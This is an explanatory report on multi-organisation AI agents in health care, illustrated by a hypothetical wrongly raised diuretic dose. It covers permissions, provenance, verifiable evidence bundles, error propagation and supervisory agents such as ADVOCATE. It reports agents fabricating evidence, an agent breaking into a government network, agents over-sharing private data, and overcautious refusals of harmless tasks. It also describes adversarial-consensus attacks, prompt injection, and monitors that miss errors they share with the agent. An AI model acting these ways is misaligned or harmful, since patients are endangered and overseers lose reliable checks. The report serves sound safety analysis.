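Version 1.0 of A2A lets an agent pause a task to get approval. If a step exceeds its authority, the agent can set the task to "authorisation required" and explain what it needs. The request goes back to whoever sent the task. If the sender is an agent working for someone else, it can pause its own task and pass the request to its own sender, and so on until the request reaches a person.

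This suits an engineer who has asked an agent to fix a website and can approve a risky step. It works less well in the woman's case, because the request would go back to the monitoring company, which has no authority to approve a prescription. The clinic would need its own way to reach a nurse or doctor, which A2A allows but does not provide.

An approval also needs limits. Under A2A, pausing a task does not itself grant permission, and an agent must not assume that approval given during one pause covers later messages about the same task. But the current draft specification explicitly leaves open what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. If a nurse approved an 80 mg dose on Monday, A2A alone would not determine whether the agent could reuse that approval on Thursday.

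### How permission passes between agents

The woman, or someone entitled to act for her, consents to the monitoring company collecting her weights and sharing them with the clinic. Her cardiologist has the legal power to prescribe. The monitoring company has only that consent, so it cannot authorise its agent to prescribe. For the three agents to adjust her dose without asking anyone, the cardiologist and the clinic must delegate the authority to do so.

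The permission should narrow at each step. The cardiologist might let the clinic's prescribing agent keep this patient's diuretic between 40 and 80 mg a day for three months. The clinic might let vendor A's agent request changes within that range but not make them. The pharmacy's agent needs permission only to fill one prescription. Otherwise, an agent could pass on all its permissions, including access to other patients.

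AGNTCY distinguishes standing authority from authority tied to one task. Its software already enforces standing authority: an administrator lists the tools that an agent may use and marks those that need a person's approval. With standing authority alone, vendor B's agent might be able to prescribe for any patient on any day. AGNTCY has also sketched, but does not yet issue, a digital permit for a single task. The permit would name the person who approved it, the agents acting for that person, the task, the permitted action and what the action may affect, and it would expire after a short time.

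*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) presents a prototype that checks a chain of permissions. Each link is a signed statement of who grants permission, to whom, for what and until when. Each link after the first also contains a code calculated from the previous link, so nobody can replace an earlier link without being detected.

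The prototype enforces narrowing by requiring everything in a later permission to appear unchanged in the earlier one. This rule is easy to check but crude. If the cardiologist allowed up to 80 mg and the clinic tried to pass on permission for up to 60 mg, the prototype would presumably reject the stricter limit, because "60" does not appear in the original.

The simplest way to end a permission is to let it expire. A short lifetime limits the damage from a permission that nobody remembers to withdraw, but permissions then have to be renewed more often. The alternative is to check the permission again before each action. AGNTCY's tools do this, so an administrator's change can take effect the next time an agent tries to use a tool.

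Rechecking permission is harder across organisations. If the cardiologist withdraws permission, the clinic can update its own system at once, but the pharmacy may still hold a signed permit that looks valid. The pharmacy has to ask the clinic whether the permit is still valid, or the clinic has to notify the pharmacy. Alshammari and Bahsi's prototype does not automate checks for whether its signing keys have been withdrawn.

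Technical standards cannot determine who should have these permissions. ASTP/ONC thinks trust frameworks and governance agreements "may be necessary" to define how health systems and AI vendors establish, monitor and revoke trust. Such an agreement could state which companies may request dose changes and how quickly a clinic must tell a pharmacy that a permission has been withdrawn. ASTP/ONC describes identity, authorisation and delegation for agents as still evolving. Federal work on agents' identities includes the NIST draft by Booth and colleagues, but its first stage does not cover an exchange like the woman's.

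### Free text or fixed messages

The sample message above is in ordinary English. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and Microsoft have developed this way of communicating for health care under the name "conversational interoperability". Two agents exchange questions and answers in free text until they have the information they need. They use A2A to communicate and MCP to reach their own data.

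Mark Kramer of MITRE makes the case for it in the ASTP/ONC collection. Standards take years to write and adopt, and they work best for common transactions such as electronic prescriptions and insurance claims. For other uses of health data, Kramer counts about 1,000 published guides that nobody has implemented. Nursing homes, dialysis centres, housing authorities and small practices may never have the staff to build a separate connection for each use.

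One of Kramer's examples is a request for an MRI scan of an amateur footballer's injured knee. The insurer requires at least 14 days of simpler treatment first. The patient has met this requirement, but the documents have to show it. A missing date on a fixed form might lead to a denial, but if the agents exchanged free text, the insurer's agent could ask for the date and the other agent could look it up in the record.

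The weakness of free text is that only another AI model or a person can interpret it. If a message has a fixed type, an ordinary program can check that the dose is a number with a unit, that it falls within an agreed range and that this sender may send this type of message. Developers can also test in advance whether a product handles every permitted message correctly, which is impossible with free text because nobody can list every sentence an agent might write. Kramer accepts that trust would have to rest on experience in real use rather than conformance tests, and that agents would need guardrails to stay within their mandates. Participants tried the approach at an HL7 testing event in September 2025, and in February 2026 Kramer named pilots as the next step.

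Kramer's own reasoning supports using fixed messages for dose changes. Prescriptions are common and repetitive, and Kramer thinks electronic prescribing is one of the areas where standards work best. Free text is most useful in rarer exchanges with many exceptions, where an error is also more likely to cause a delay than an injury. Insulin systems that combine devices from different makers already rely on fixed messages.

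Still, a fixed message alone would not have protected the woman, because a wrong weight passes a format check. A conversation might have helped if vendor B's agent had asked whether she had swollen ankles or was short of breath. But the designers of a fixed message could make such checks compulsory, for example with a required field for a second weighing, whereas an agent using free text might not ask.

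Developers can also combine structured data and text in one A2A message. Vendor A's agent could send its proposed dose in FHIR format with an explanation in English. The clinic's software would check the structured part and ignore any instruction that appeared only in the text. HL7's chief AI officer expects the organisation to explore how to adapt MCP and A2A for use with FHIR (Vreeman, 2025, *Building the Standards Infrastructure for Healthcare AI*).

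### Labels for data that AI has influenced

After the woman's fall, someone would have to work out which parts of her record came from AI. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* explains how to record this. Its basic tool is a tag showing that some kind of AI influenced a FHIR resource. The tag covers the whole resource, even if the AI wrote only one line.

The tag prompts readers to look for more detail in a linked provenance record, which can identify the AI system and its input and output data. The guide describes the model itself with a model card, a standard summary in a format from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2026). A later draft of the guide adds a way to record how confident the AI was.

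Such records can follow a chain of AI systems in which one works from another's output. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) describes a team that already keeps them by hand. The team saves the text from a speech-recognition system as a separate resource, with its own label and provenance, before a second AI uses it. If the final note contains an error, a reader can see which step introduced it.

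The woman's new prescription would carry the AI tag, but her false weight probably would not, because it came from a scale. A pharmacist who trusted untagged data more than tagged data would mistakenly doubt the prescription before the weight. The provenance record would be more useful than the tag. If it listed the weight as the reason for the new dose, the pharmacist could follow the link and see that the decision rested entirely on readings from one device. This works only if the pharmacy can open the clinic's record or the clinic sends the provenance with the prescription.

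HL7 held a ballot on the guide in January 2026 and has since made the tag compulsory for any system that follows the guide. In August, according to Health Samurai, the team was preparing a first version for trial use and planned to test it in September. Vreeman acknowledges that organisations have never been very keen to standardise provenance, since each records it in its own way, but expects AI to change that. HL7 has no power to make anyone keep such records.

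### Evidence that an outsider can check

A provenance record is only as reliable as the organisation that keeps it. If the clinic and the monitoring company disagreed about who had asked for the higher dose, each could produce its own records, and a reviewer would have to decide which to believe. Alshammari and Bahsi designed their prototype for such disputes. For each message between organisations, it saves a file of evidence, called a bundle, that an outsider can check without access to either side's systems.

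The sender first signs the exact message. The system then calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character of the message, and adds it to a shared log that should only grow. The log's operator regularly signs a summary of everything in the log so far, called a checkpoint, and a witness signs it too. The bundle contains the message, the signatures and a mathematical proof that the message's hash is in the log. It can also contain proof that entries were only added between two checkpoints, so that a reviewer can detect whether any were deleted or altered in that time.

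Bundles can also refer to one another. In the prototype's health care example, a general practitioner's agent refers a patient to a consultant, the consultant's agent orders an MRI, the imaging provider's agent returns the result, and an agent submits a claim to the insurer. The signed claim includes a reference to the exact result it relies on. In the woman's case, the dose request could likewise refer to the message that reported her weight.

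The researchers discovered the need for that reference during testing. An earlier version checked that a claim came with a valid result for the right patient and examination, but not that the claim had cited that result. When the researchers substituted another genuine result from the same case, the software accepted it in all 50 attempts. After they added the signed reference, it rejected all 200 attempts that used a wrong result or a wrong log entry. Without this change, an organisation in a dispute could have replaced unfavourable evidence with a result that suited it better.

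In another test, the researchers deliberately damaged 17 bundles, for example by altering the message, corrupting a signature or removing the earlier result. The software rejected all 17. Each bundle had a single, known fault, so the test does not show how the software would fare against an attacker looking for new ones.

The researchers also measured speed and bundle size, using 300 synthetic cases with four messages each. A typical bundle took up between 4.6 and 6.9 kilobytes. Checking a claim typically took 0.93 seconds with every check switched on, and 0.35 seconds without the check of the full list of past checkpoints. That is fast enough for a dispute over a single message, but the software reads the whole list each time, and this list had only 1,200 entries. In a separate measurement, reading it took about 0.58 seconds per claim. If the time grew in proportion, a list of a million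 entries would take about eight minutes. The researchers plan to make this step faster.

The table applies the main pieces of evidence to the woman's dose request.

| Evidence in the bundle | What it would support | What it would leave unproven |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's signature | The monitoring company's key signed this exact request | That the weight was right |
| The log entry and checkpoint | The request was in the log by that checkpoint | That the clinic received it |
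| The clinic's signed receipt | The clinic's system accepted the request for processing | That a person read it, or that the dose changed |
| The chain of permissions | The sender had delegated authority for the request | That a higher dose was safe |

Even these conclusions depend on some trust. Anyone with a stolen signing key could produce valid signatures, and the system offers no protection if all the parties that produce the evidence collude. The witness is meant to be independent of the log's operator, but in the prototype both ran under the same administration. The tests used synthetic messages on a single computer, so they did not cover delays between organisations or the work of managing keys at hundreds of clinics.

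A missing bundle proves nothing, so an organisation that wanted to avoid scrutiny might not keep one. The parties would have to agree beforehand which messages need bundles and who stores them. They would also have to protect the patient's privacy, because a reviewer who checks a bundle can read the message inside it. Alshammari and Bahsi intend to develop versions of the bundle that reveal less.

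## What goes wrong when an agent acts on another agent's word?

An agent that relies on another agent's message can pass on an error, mistake agreement for proof, follow a message that someone has tampered with, or reveal too much in reply. These failures have different causes, so a defence against one may do nothing about another. In the invented woman's case, they would look like this:

- An honest error: her scale is faulty, and three agents in turn act on the false weight.
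- A false consensus: several agents agree that she is retaining fluid, but only because they have all read the same weight.
- A corrupted message: someone changes the dose in the request before it reaches the clinic.
- Over-sharing: the clinic's agent sends the pharmacy her whole medical history with the prescription.

Most of the experiments on these failures use exam questions or invented scenarios, and many use models that are a year or more old.

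### The arithmetic of a chain

Error propagation is the spread of one agent's mistake through the agents that rely on its output. Even small error rates add up along a chain. Suppose that changing a dose takes five steps: weighing the patient, judging the trend, proposing a dose, prescribing it and dispensing it. If each step is right 98% of the time, however the other steps went, and nobody checks anything, the chance that all five are right is:

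0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

In 1,000 dose changes, about 96 would contain at least one error.

The 98% is an assumption and may be too high for difficult work. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of single agents working in health records, GPT-5.5 scored about 41% to 55%, depending on the measure. Those scores are for whole tasks, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. One failed run shows how an error could enter a chain. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right records for a patient with a hormone deficiency, but misinterpreted a laboratory result and changed the diagnosis. It then recommended a drug that the patient did not need and that can cause fluid overload. A second agent that received only the recommendation would have had no sign of the mistake.

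The 90% estimate is too pessimistic if later agents correct earlier errors. According to *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the receiving agent can pass on an error, correct it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. If each step after the first corrected half of the errors that reached it and turned 2% of right answers into wrong ones, the chain would end with the right answer about 96% of the time.

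Real agents may correct far fewer errors than that. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak in which one agent made a plan, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

The 90% estimate is too high for a patient whose case misleads several agents at once. It is an average over all patients, and it assumes the agents' errors are independent. If the errors share a cause, such as a faulty scale, they are concentrated in the same few patients. The average may not get worse, but a patient weighed on a faulty scale has much less than a 90% chance of getting the right dose.

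Having one agent check another is also less useful when the same things cause both to make errors. If two agents each make errors in 2% of cases, independently of each other, both will be wrong in 0.04% of cases. If the same cases mislead both agents, that rises to 2%, which is 50 times as high. Kim and colleagues evaluated more than 350 AI models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

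Developers can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran the same question with and without a planted error and measured how much each agent's output changed. They combined these measurements to predict how strongly an error would affect the whole system. The predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, compared with 0.47 for a method that did not model the separate steps. They also used the measurements to find a weak point, and giving the agent there extra evidence to consult raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points.

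The tests used three models from Alibaba's Qwen family and no patient records. The method also requires running every agent repeatedly under controlled conditions, which none of the three organisations in the woman's case could do alone.

### How far an error travels

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs to the point where the error began. Five recorded steps typically separated the origin of the error from its first visible symptom. Often, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it.

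In one set of records, a misread observation typically took 8.5 steps to surface, compared with five for an invented fact. These figures rest on only 10 and 25 cases. If the difference is real, the error in the woman's case could take longer to surface, because a weight from a real device is more like a misread observation than an invented fact. In 90% of one system's failed runs, evidence against the error was available but the agents did not use it. The study covered only failures, so it cannot show how often agents catch an error in time.

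*Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care* (Athni, 2026), a commentary in a medical journal, gives a hypothetical example from an emergency department. Agent A, which reads X-rays for long-bone fractures, mislabels a complex fracture as simple. It sends the label to agent B, which decides who gets a room first, and to agent C, which helps triage patients and allocate resources. Both treat the label as accurate, so the patient may wait longer and get fewer resources.

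A nurse who saw that B and C agreed might take this as confirmation, although both decisions rest on a single reading of one X-ray. Athni suggests the radiologist on call should review the classification. That would help because the radiologist can look at the X-ray, while B and C have only the label.

### Moltbook and the AI Village

Athni compares such hospital systems to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. According to the commentary, agents there repeated misleading posts without questioning them, which spread the original error through a discussion. Athni acknowledges that people prompted many of the most sensational posts, but still thinks Moltbook illustrates the risks well.

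The evidence that people steered much of the activity is strong. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to separate agents that ran on a schedule from agents that people were prompting. Of 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% appeared autonomous, 54.8% appeared to be under human influence, and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena Li examined started with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is indirect evidence, since a technical fault could also make an agent post irregularly, but *When Agents Talk* (2026) also supports this conclusion. It describes how people wrote the files that set the agents' beliefs and posting rules, and how some got around the checks meant to keep humans out.

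Messages also spread less readily than the comparison suggests. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examined a chain message with a request that agents copy it into all their future posts. Seven bots, probably under one person's control, produced most of the copies. Some other agents reposted the message, but there was no evidence that it spread further from them, and their reposts stopped when the bots stopped.

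Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that errors multiply among agents on their own, though it does suggest that a few people can use agents to flood a network with messages. It also doesn't show that hospital agents are safe, because an agent on Moltbook could ignore a post, whereas a prescribing agent's job is to act on the requests it receives.

The AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, is a closer comparison. Reid and colleagues describe how four agents were organising an event there in mid-2025 when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. A Claude model was asked to look it up and created an empty file with a matching name, which the other agents took as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

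These models are old now, and the mistake only wasted time. But the error still spread between agents from different vendors through a shared file, much as the woman's false weight could spread through her medical record. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a 2026 survey, cites similar evidence from medical agent teams. Errors spread most easily when all the agents worked from a shared pool of information, while decentralised teams absorbed more of them.

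### False consensus

Several agents that agree can be more reliable than one, if they reached their answers separately. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents consult one another. Three agents each answered a medical exam question alone, read a short report on all three analyses, and then answered again. The study used 1,272 American and 2,000 Vietnamese questions and three models that anyone can download: Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B.

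Consultation made the agents agree more often, but it made their agreement a less reliable sign that they were right. On the American questions, unanimous final answers were right 81–94% of the time, depending on the model, when the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58–63% of the time when they had started with a two-to-one split. Someone who saw only the final vote could not tell these cases apart. When the lone dissenter had the right answer, it switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59–72% of cases.

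The researchers also scored how well agreement identified wrong answers, on a scale where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. The score fell from 62–69 before consultation to 54–57 afterwards. It also fell when the group consisted of three different models, so buying agents from several vendors would not by itself prevent the problem.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend using the votes cast before the consultation to decide which cases a clinician should see. In one test, the system kept 80% of the questions and referred the rest. When it used the first votes to decide which to keep, 10.2% of the answers it kept were wrong, compared with 15.5% when it used the final votes.

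Agents can also agree on a wrong answer without consulting each other. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight separate AI answers to each medical question. On three sets of questions, 13.4–22.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and on a much harder set 79% were. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving it documents with evidence against its answer overturned 14.0–26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers but only 3.3–5.5% of the right ones.

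Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Catching Agents*, tested social pressure more directly, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. They gave an agent a medical question along with a wrong answer from one or two other agents. The agent never adopted the wrong answer in 20 cases when one agent gave it, but did so in 15 of 40 cases when two did, although it had not chosen that answer when working alone. In another 100 cases, the agent adopted 42% of wrong answers stated confidently but only 14% of hedged ones.

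The effect was larger with X-rays. When two other agents gave the same wrong reading, the agent also gave it in 97–100% of cases, compared with 40–46% when it worked alone. This test used only 35 images from ten patients.

In one variation, which resembles a chain between vendors, the wrong answer came from an automated screening system earlier in the process instead of from fellow agents. Compared with a control, this raised the share of cases in which the agent gave that answer by 26 percentage points with Flash and 22 with Flash-Lite. A prescribing agent that receives a request from a monitoring system is in a similar position and has no second opinion to compare with the request.

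In these tests, telling the agents to review one another critically reduced adoption of the wrong answer in 120 hard cases from 64% to 12%. The devil's advocate study concerned a different kind of error, so the two results need not conflict. An agent that has given up its own correct answer under pressure can return to it, but one that would have been wrong anyway needs new information. The woman's prescribing agent would need it too, because reading the same false weight more critically would not reveal the error, while a second weighing could.

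### Deliberately corrupted messages

An attacker can also fake a consensus. In an experiment reported in *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025), four assistant agents pressed an "AI doctor" to prescribe the wrong treatment. For high blood pressure, for example, the right answer was lisinopril, a standard drug, but the assistants all recommended hydroxyzine, a sedating antihistamine, citing vague safety concerns and updated protocols. The AI doctor gave in and prescribed hydroxyzine.

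The main test covered 50 questions and mostly used Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers compared several kinds of AI doctor, then added a verifier agent that checked the final prescription against the correct treatment.

| AI doctor | Harmful prescriptions |
|---|---|
| Follows the assistants automatically if more than three agree | 100% |
| Told to respect the majority | 98% |
| Given no instruction to favour the majority | 98% |
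| Told to respect the majority, with a verifier | 0% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The verifier relied on the same answers that the researchers used for scoring, so its perfect result was almost guaranteed. A verifier in a clinic would have to work out the right treatment for a particular patient. The experiment also counted any departure from the expected answer as harmful, even a small difference in dose, and the third AI doctor often chose the right drug at a different dose. The researchers did not report how the AI doctors performed without an attack, so some of the 98% might be ordinary disagreement with the answer key.

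The experiment supports checking against a source that the other agents cannot influence, but that source has to let the verifier check the particular fact that is wrong. A verifier with only heart failure guidelines could have approved the woman's higher dose, because a gain of 2.5 kg in a week can justify one if the gain is real. The experiment does not show how well supervisory agents work in practice.

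In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or a document, and the agent follows them. Athni warns that one such text could affect every agent that relies on the first agent's output. Security experts told Bettelheim that an outsider might take over an agent working under a physician and use it to look up sensitive information across a hospital's systems. Digitally signing the agent's messages would not stop this, because the genuine agent would still be sending them.

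Models may also grant a request from a fellow agent that they would refuse from a person.

### Scoring messages for trust

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, argue that agents lack the scepticism that people apply to incoming information. Their defence uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of its input. They found that attention patterns in Llama-3.1-8B differed between sound and unsound messages. Ratings by another model, GPT-4o, separated the two kinds much less clearly.

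The researchers assembled more than 20,000 sample messages. Each unsound message failed just one of six standards: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, freedom from bias, clarity or language quality. For each standard, they trained a simple statistical model to recognise the attention pattern associated with it. The system blocks a new message if it scores badly on any standard. When the score for factual accuracy is uncertain, another model checks the message with a web search.

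In tests on physics, mathematics, programming and general reasoning, the system caught 77–90% of corrupted messages and wrongly flagged 7–10% of clean ones. Asking a model to rate each message caught only 50–68% of corrupted messages. Against one attack that altered messages on their way between agents, the system cut the attacker's success rate from 94.6% to 23.5%.

False alarms would be a serious problem if attacks were rare. Suppose that 10 of a clinic's 10,000 messages were corrupt. At a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 8%, the system would catch eight of them and block about 800 clean messages. Staff would have to sort through roughly 100 false alarms for each corrupt message caught, while patients waited for their medicines.

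The system can also keep a record of each agent and remove any that is flagged on more than 80% of its last 20 tasks. In the tests, this caught every malicious agent and removed no others. But it would not catch a reliable monitoring agent with one faulty scale among thousands of good ones. The score for a single message would probably not help either, because "Patient 4471 has gained 2.5 kg" is clear, relevant and consistent, and no web search could show that it is false.

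### Sharing more than the task needs

Trust also affects what information an agent reveals. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,488 exchanges in which one agent asked for help and another held sensitive information. In one scenario, the first agent needed a project team's total salary cost. The second could send only the total or add names, individual salaries and home addresses. The researchers set the second agent's trust in the first to low, medium or high, and counted how often it revealed more than the task required.

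| Model | Over-sharing at low trust | At medium trust | At high trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Xu and colleagues report that higher trust also made the agents more successful at their tasks. However, their success rates for Llama are identical to its over-sharing rates, so readers cannot judge the size of the benefit from them. The trust setting also directly relaxed the rules on disclosure, so part of the increase in over-sharing came from the experiment's design. None of the 19 scenarios involved health care. They were set in a company, a deep-sea archaeology project and a Mars colony.

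Agents shared too much in 41% of exchanges with unexpected or urgent requests, but in only 20% of exchanges with an impostor. If that holds in hospitals, a hurried request from a genuine partner could be a greater risk to privacy than an obvious attack.

The researchers tried two defences. One split sensitive information among several agents, so that no single agent could reveal all of it. At high trust, this cut Llama's over-sharing from 71% to 38%, but at low trust the rate rose from 5% to 15%, partly because the extra messages between agents counted as slight exposure. The other defence added a guardian agent to check replies before they were sent, which cut the high-trust rate to 36%.

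Instructions alone are not enough to protect privacy. Reid and colleagues cite work by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models leaked private information in about 40% of meeting-summary tasks, despite explicit instructions to protect it. A stronger control gives agents placeholders instead of real data. A separate program fills in each value only if the recipient has permission to see it.

It is hard to say how much information the pharmacy needs to fill the woman's prescription safely. It doesn't need to know that she lives alone to dispense tablets. It doesn't need her weight either, but a pharmacist who saw the weight next to the new dose might question both. A rule that allowed the clinic to share only what dispensing requires would protect her privacy but remove a chance to catch the error. The clinic and pharmacy would have to agree on what a safe check requires and share that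 much.

### Current models and documented harm

The newest models may resist some of these failures better. *SEAM* (2026) tested single agents that operate a computer on harmful tasks and harmless versions of them. At its low effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed none of the harmful tasks, and in 90.3% of them it stopped and named the risk. GPT-6.1 Sol, also at low effort, completed 3.6%. Opus 5.5's caution had a drawback, since it finished only 78.4% of the harmless tasks. In a clinic, unfinished tasks could mean delays for patients who need a new dose.

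These results do not show how the same models would treat a request from another company's agent. There appears to be no published test in which the latest models from different vendors exchange instructions about a patient's care. The medical experiments on false consensus used older or smaller models, so their exact rates may not apply to current products.

There also appears to be no public report of a patient harmed because one AI agent acted on another's message. The known incidents involve data. Besides the meeting assistant in Ontario, Bettelheim describes an OpenAI agent that was researching Australian health spending in the summer of 2026. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the agent broke into non-public parts of a government network that held information on the country's public health programme. Neither case involved one agent instructing another.

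The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because hospitals have had few places to send them. ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, opened its problem reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026, as Taylor (2026) reports in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*. Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, says the change fills a critical gap in clinical data. Even with such a network, staff have to suspect that AI was involved before they can report an AI error. The hospital that treated the woman after her fall might record only dehydration in an 82-year-old who takes a diuretic. That is common enough that nobody would ask who had raised the dose.

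## Can one AI agent supervise another?

A supervisory agent checks another agent's outputs and can stop them or send them to a person. In experiments, AI checkers catch most planted errors if they can read the patient's record. But even checkers from different vendors tend to miss the same errors. The American government's ADVOCATE programme is building a supervisory agent for heart failure care but has not yet tested it.

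### ADVOCATE's six teams

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, or ARPA-H, plans to spend $62.7 million on its ADVOCATE program over four years. Nearly half of American counties have no cardiologist, and the agency wants AI agents to look after heart failure patients between visits. The agents would answer questions, book appointments and change prescriptions, in some cases without waiting for a doctor.

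Three companies are each building a clinical agent:

- Atman Health combines a decision engine, which applies medical evidence, with a voice interface that chooses the most useful questions to ask each patient.
- Tempus AI is extending its patient app, Olivia, to monitor patients continuously and analyse their data more deeply after a meaningful change.
- Updoc keeps conversation separate from clinical authority. Its AI talks to the patient, but a system of rules written by clinicians must approve every action before it happens.

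Stanford University is building the supervisory agent, and Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in their health systems. The programme's manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, considers the supervisory agent the harder part, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

### What the supervisor sees and does

The call for proposals, ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), describes the supervisor's job. It follows both what the patient tells the clinical agent and what the agent produces. It then assesses how accurate the output is, how uncertain the agent's reasoning is, how urgent the patient's condition is and how much harm could follow. There are three possible results:

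1. The action proceeds without anyone's approval.
2. A clinician reviews it first.
3. If the clinical agent's reasoning has deteriorated, the supervisor makes a hard stop and puts the agent into a safe mode, presumably one in which it can no longer change treatment.

The supervisor also has to consider the risk that an agent will fail to act. If the hypothetical woman told an agent that she had felt dizzy for three mornings and the agent did not respond, there would be no output to check. A supervisor that also read her messages could notice that the agent had not replied.

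Stanford's design has three stages, with the most resource-intensive check last. A filter first looks for outliers, then a set of rules screens for known problems, and finally an auditing agent researches the case in depth. For each claim, the system gives a verdict and a reason that a person can inspect.

ARPA-H has not explained how a case moves from one stage to the next. If the first two stages decide which cases the auditing agent sees, the woman's dose change might never reach it, because neither her weight gain nor the new dose would stand out.

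In ADVOCATE, the health system controls the clinical agent, and the supervisor works alongside that agent and can take direct control of it through a shared protocol. The woman's three agents, however, belong to three organisations. Her clinic could put a supervisor over vendor B's prescribing agent, but that supervisor could inspect or stop the other two agents only if the monitoring company and the pharmacy agreed.

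### Independent development

The call for proposals requires developers to build and train the supervisor separately from the clinical agent. One reason is to avoid overfitting, in which a supervisor adapts too closely to one clinical agent and works badly with others. The other is to avoid "AI sycophancy", a tendency to endorse the clinical agent's answers. An organisation that wanted to build both had to submit technically independent proposals, according to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Different organisations won the two kinds of contract.

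The clinical agent and its supervisor may still have much in common. ARPA-H excludes projects that develop a foundation model (the large general-purpose model underneath an agent) from scratch, so Stanford and one of the companies could start from the same model. Both sides also train on records from the same health systems and learn from clinicians' feedback. If those records contain a recurring mistake, the clinical agent could learn to make it and the supervisor to accept it.

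### Ending approval of each output

ARPA-H says the supervisor's overarching goal is to "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians review and approve an AI's outputs before they affect care. Clinicians would see only the cases the supervisor sends them, although the agency still expects health systems to require approval in high-risk situations.

In February 2026 the agency made a high degree of automation a primary consideration in judging proposals for both kinds of agent, as the consultant Giacomo Apadula explains in *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program*. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fierce Healthcare that autonomous heart care "without clear physician oversight" raises serious safety concerns.

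### The targets

The first- and second-year targets in the January 2026 call for proposals are requirements for the teams to meet, not results.

| Measure | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical agent's serious errors | Below 5% | Below 3% |
| Clinical agent's appropriate actions | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Supervisor's judgement of the clinical agent's accuracy | Above 85% | Above 95% |
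| Supervisor's judgement of urgency and risk | Above 90% | Above 97% |
| Supervisor's response time | Under 3 seconds | Under 1 second |

BidPulsar's copy of the official notice, *Agentic AI-EnableD CardioVascular CAre TransfOrmation (ADVOCATE) Innovative Solutions Opening (ISO)*, lists two later amendments, both from February 2026. The second narrowed the clinical agent's job to heart failure, but neither amendment's list of changes includes the section with the targets. The teams' contracts may contain different figures.

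Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the agents independently, first with synthetic data and simulated patients and later with real people. Proposals were due in April 2026 and the first evaluation starts nine months into the programme, so it cannot begin before 2027. Teams that do badly may lose their place. In the final phase, health systems will randomly assign patients to the clinical agent or to usual care. That comparison would show whether the whole arrangement helps patients, but not how much of the benefit comes from the supervisor.

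The 95% target for judging accuracy does not separate missed errors from false alarms. Suppose 3% of a clinical agent's actions are serious errors and the rest are fine. A supervisor that approved everything would be right 97% of the time and would exceed the target without catching a single error.

### What 95% would mean in practice

Imagine that a clinical agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 3%, or 3,000, are serious errors. The supervisor catches 95% of these errors and wrongly flags 5% of the other 97,000 actions:

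- Serious errors caught: 3,000 × 0.95 = 2,850
- Serious errors that pass: 3,000 − 2,850 = 150
- False alarms: 97,000 × 0.05 = 4,850
- Flags sent to clinicians: 2,850 + 4,850 = 7,700

Clinicians would receive one flag for every 13 actions, and 63% of the flags would be false alarms. It is unclear whether they could review that many flags carefully.

Now suppose the supervisor and the clinical agent share a weakness, so that the supervisor cannot detect half of the serious errors. It misses all 1,500 of those and still misses 5% of the other 1,500, which is 75. In total, it misses 1,575 serious errors, more than ten times as many as before.

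The number of flags would fall from 7,700 to 6,275 because the supervisor would catch fewer real errors and raise the same number of false alarms. A busy clinic might mistake this drop for an improvement.

### How well AI checkers read medical records

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) reports the closest published test of such a supervisor. The test started with AI agents' correct work in a simulated record system and added a single error to each of 416 copies, such as a tenfold overdose, the wrong patient or a skipped blood test. Six AI models, all free to download, then judged the correct and faulty versions separately.

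The judges' accuracy depended most on the information they received. When they received only the agent's final answer, they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct versions and could not tell a faulty version from a correct one if both gave the same answer. When they also received the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data returned by the record system, they wrongly flagged about 6% of the correct versions and caught most errors.

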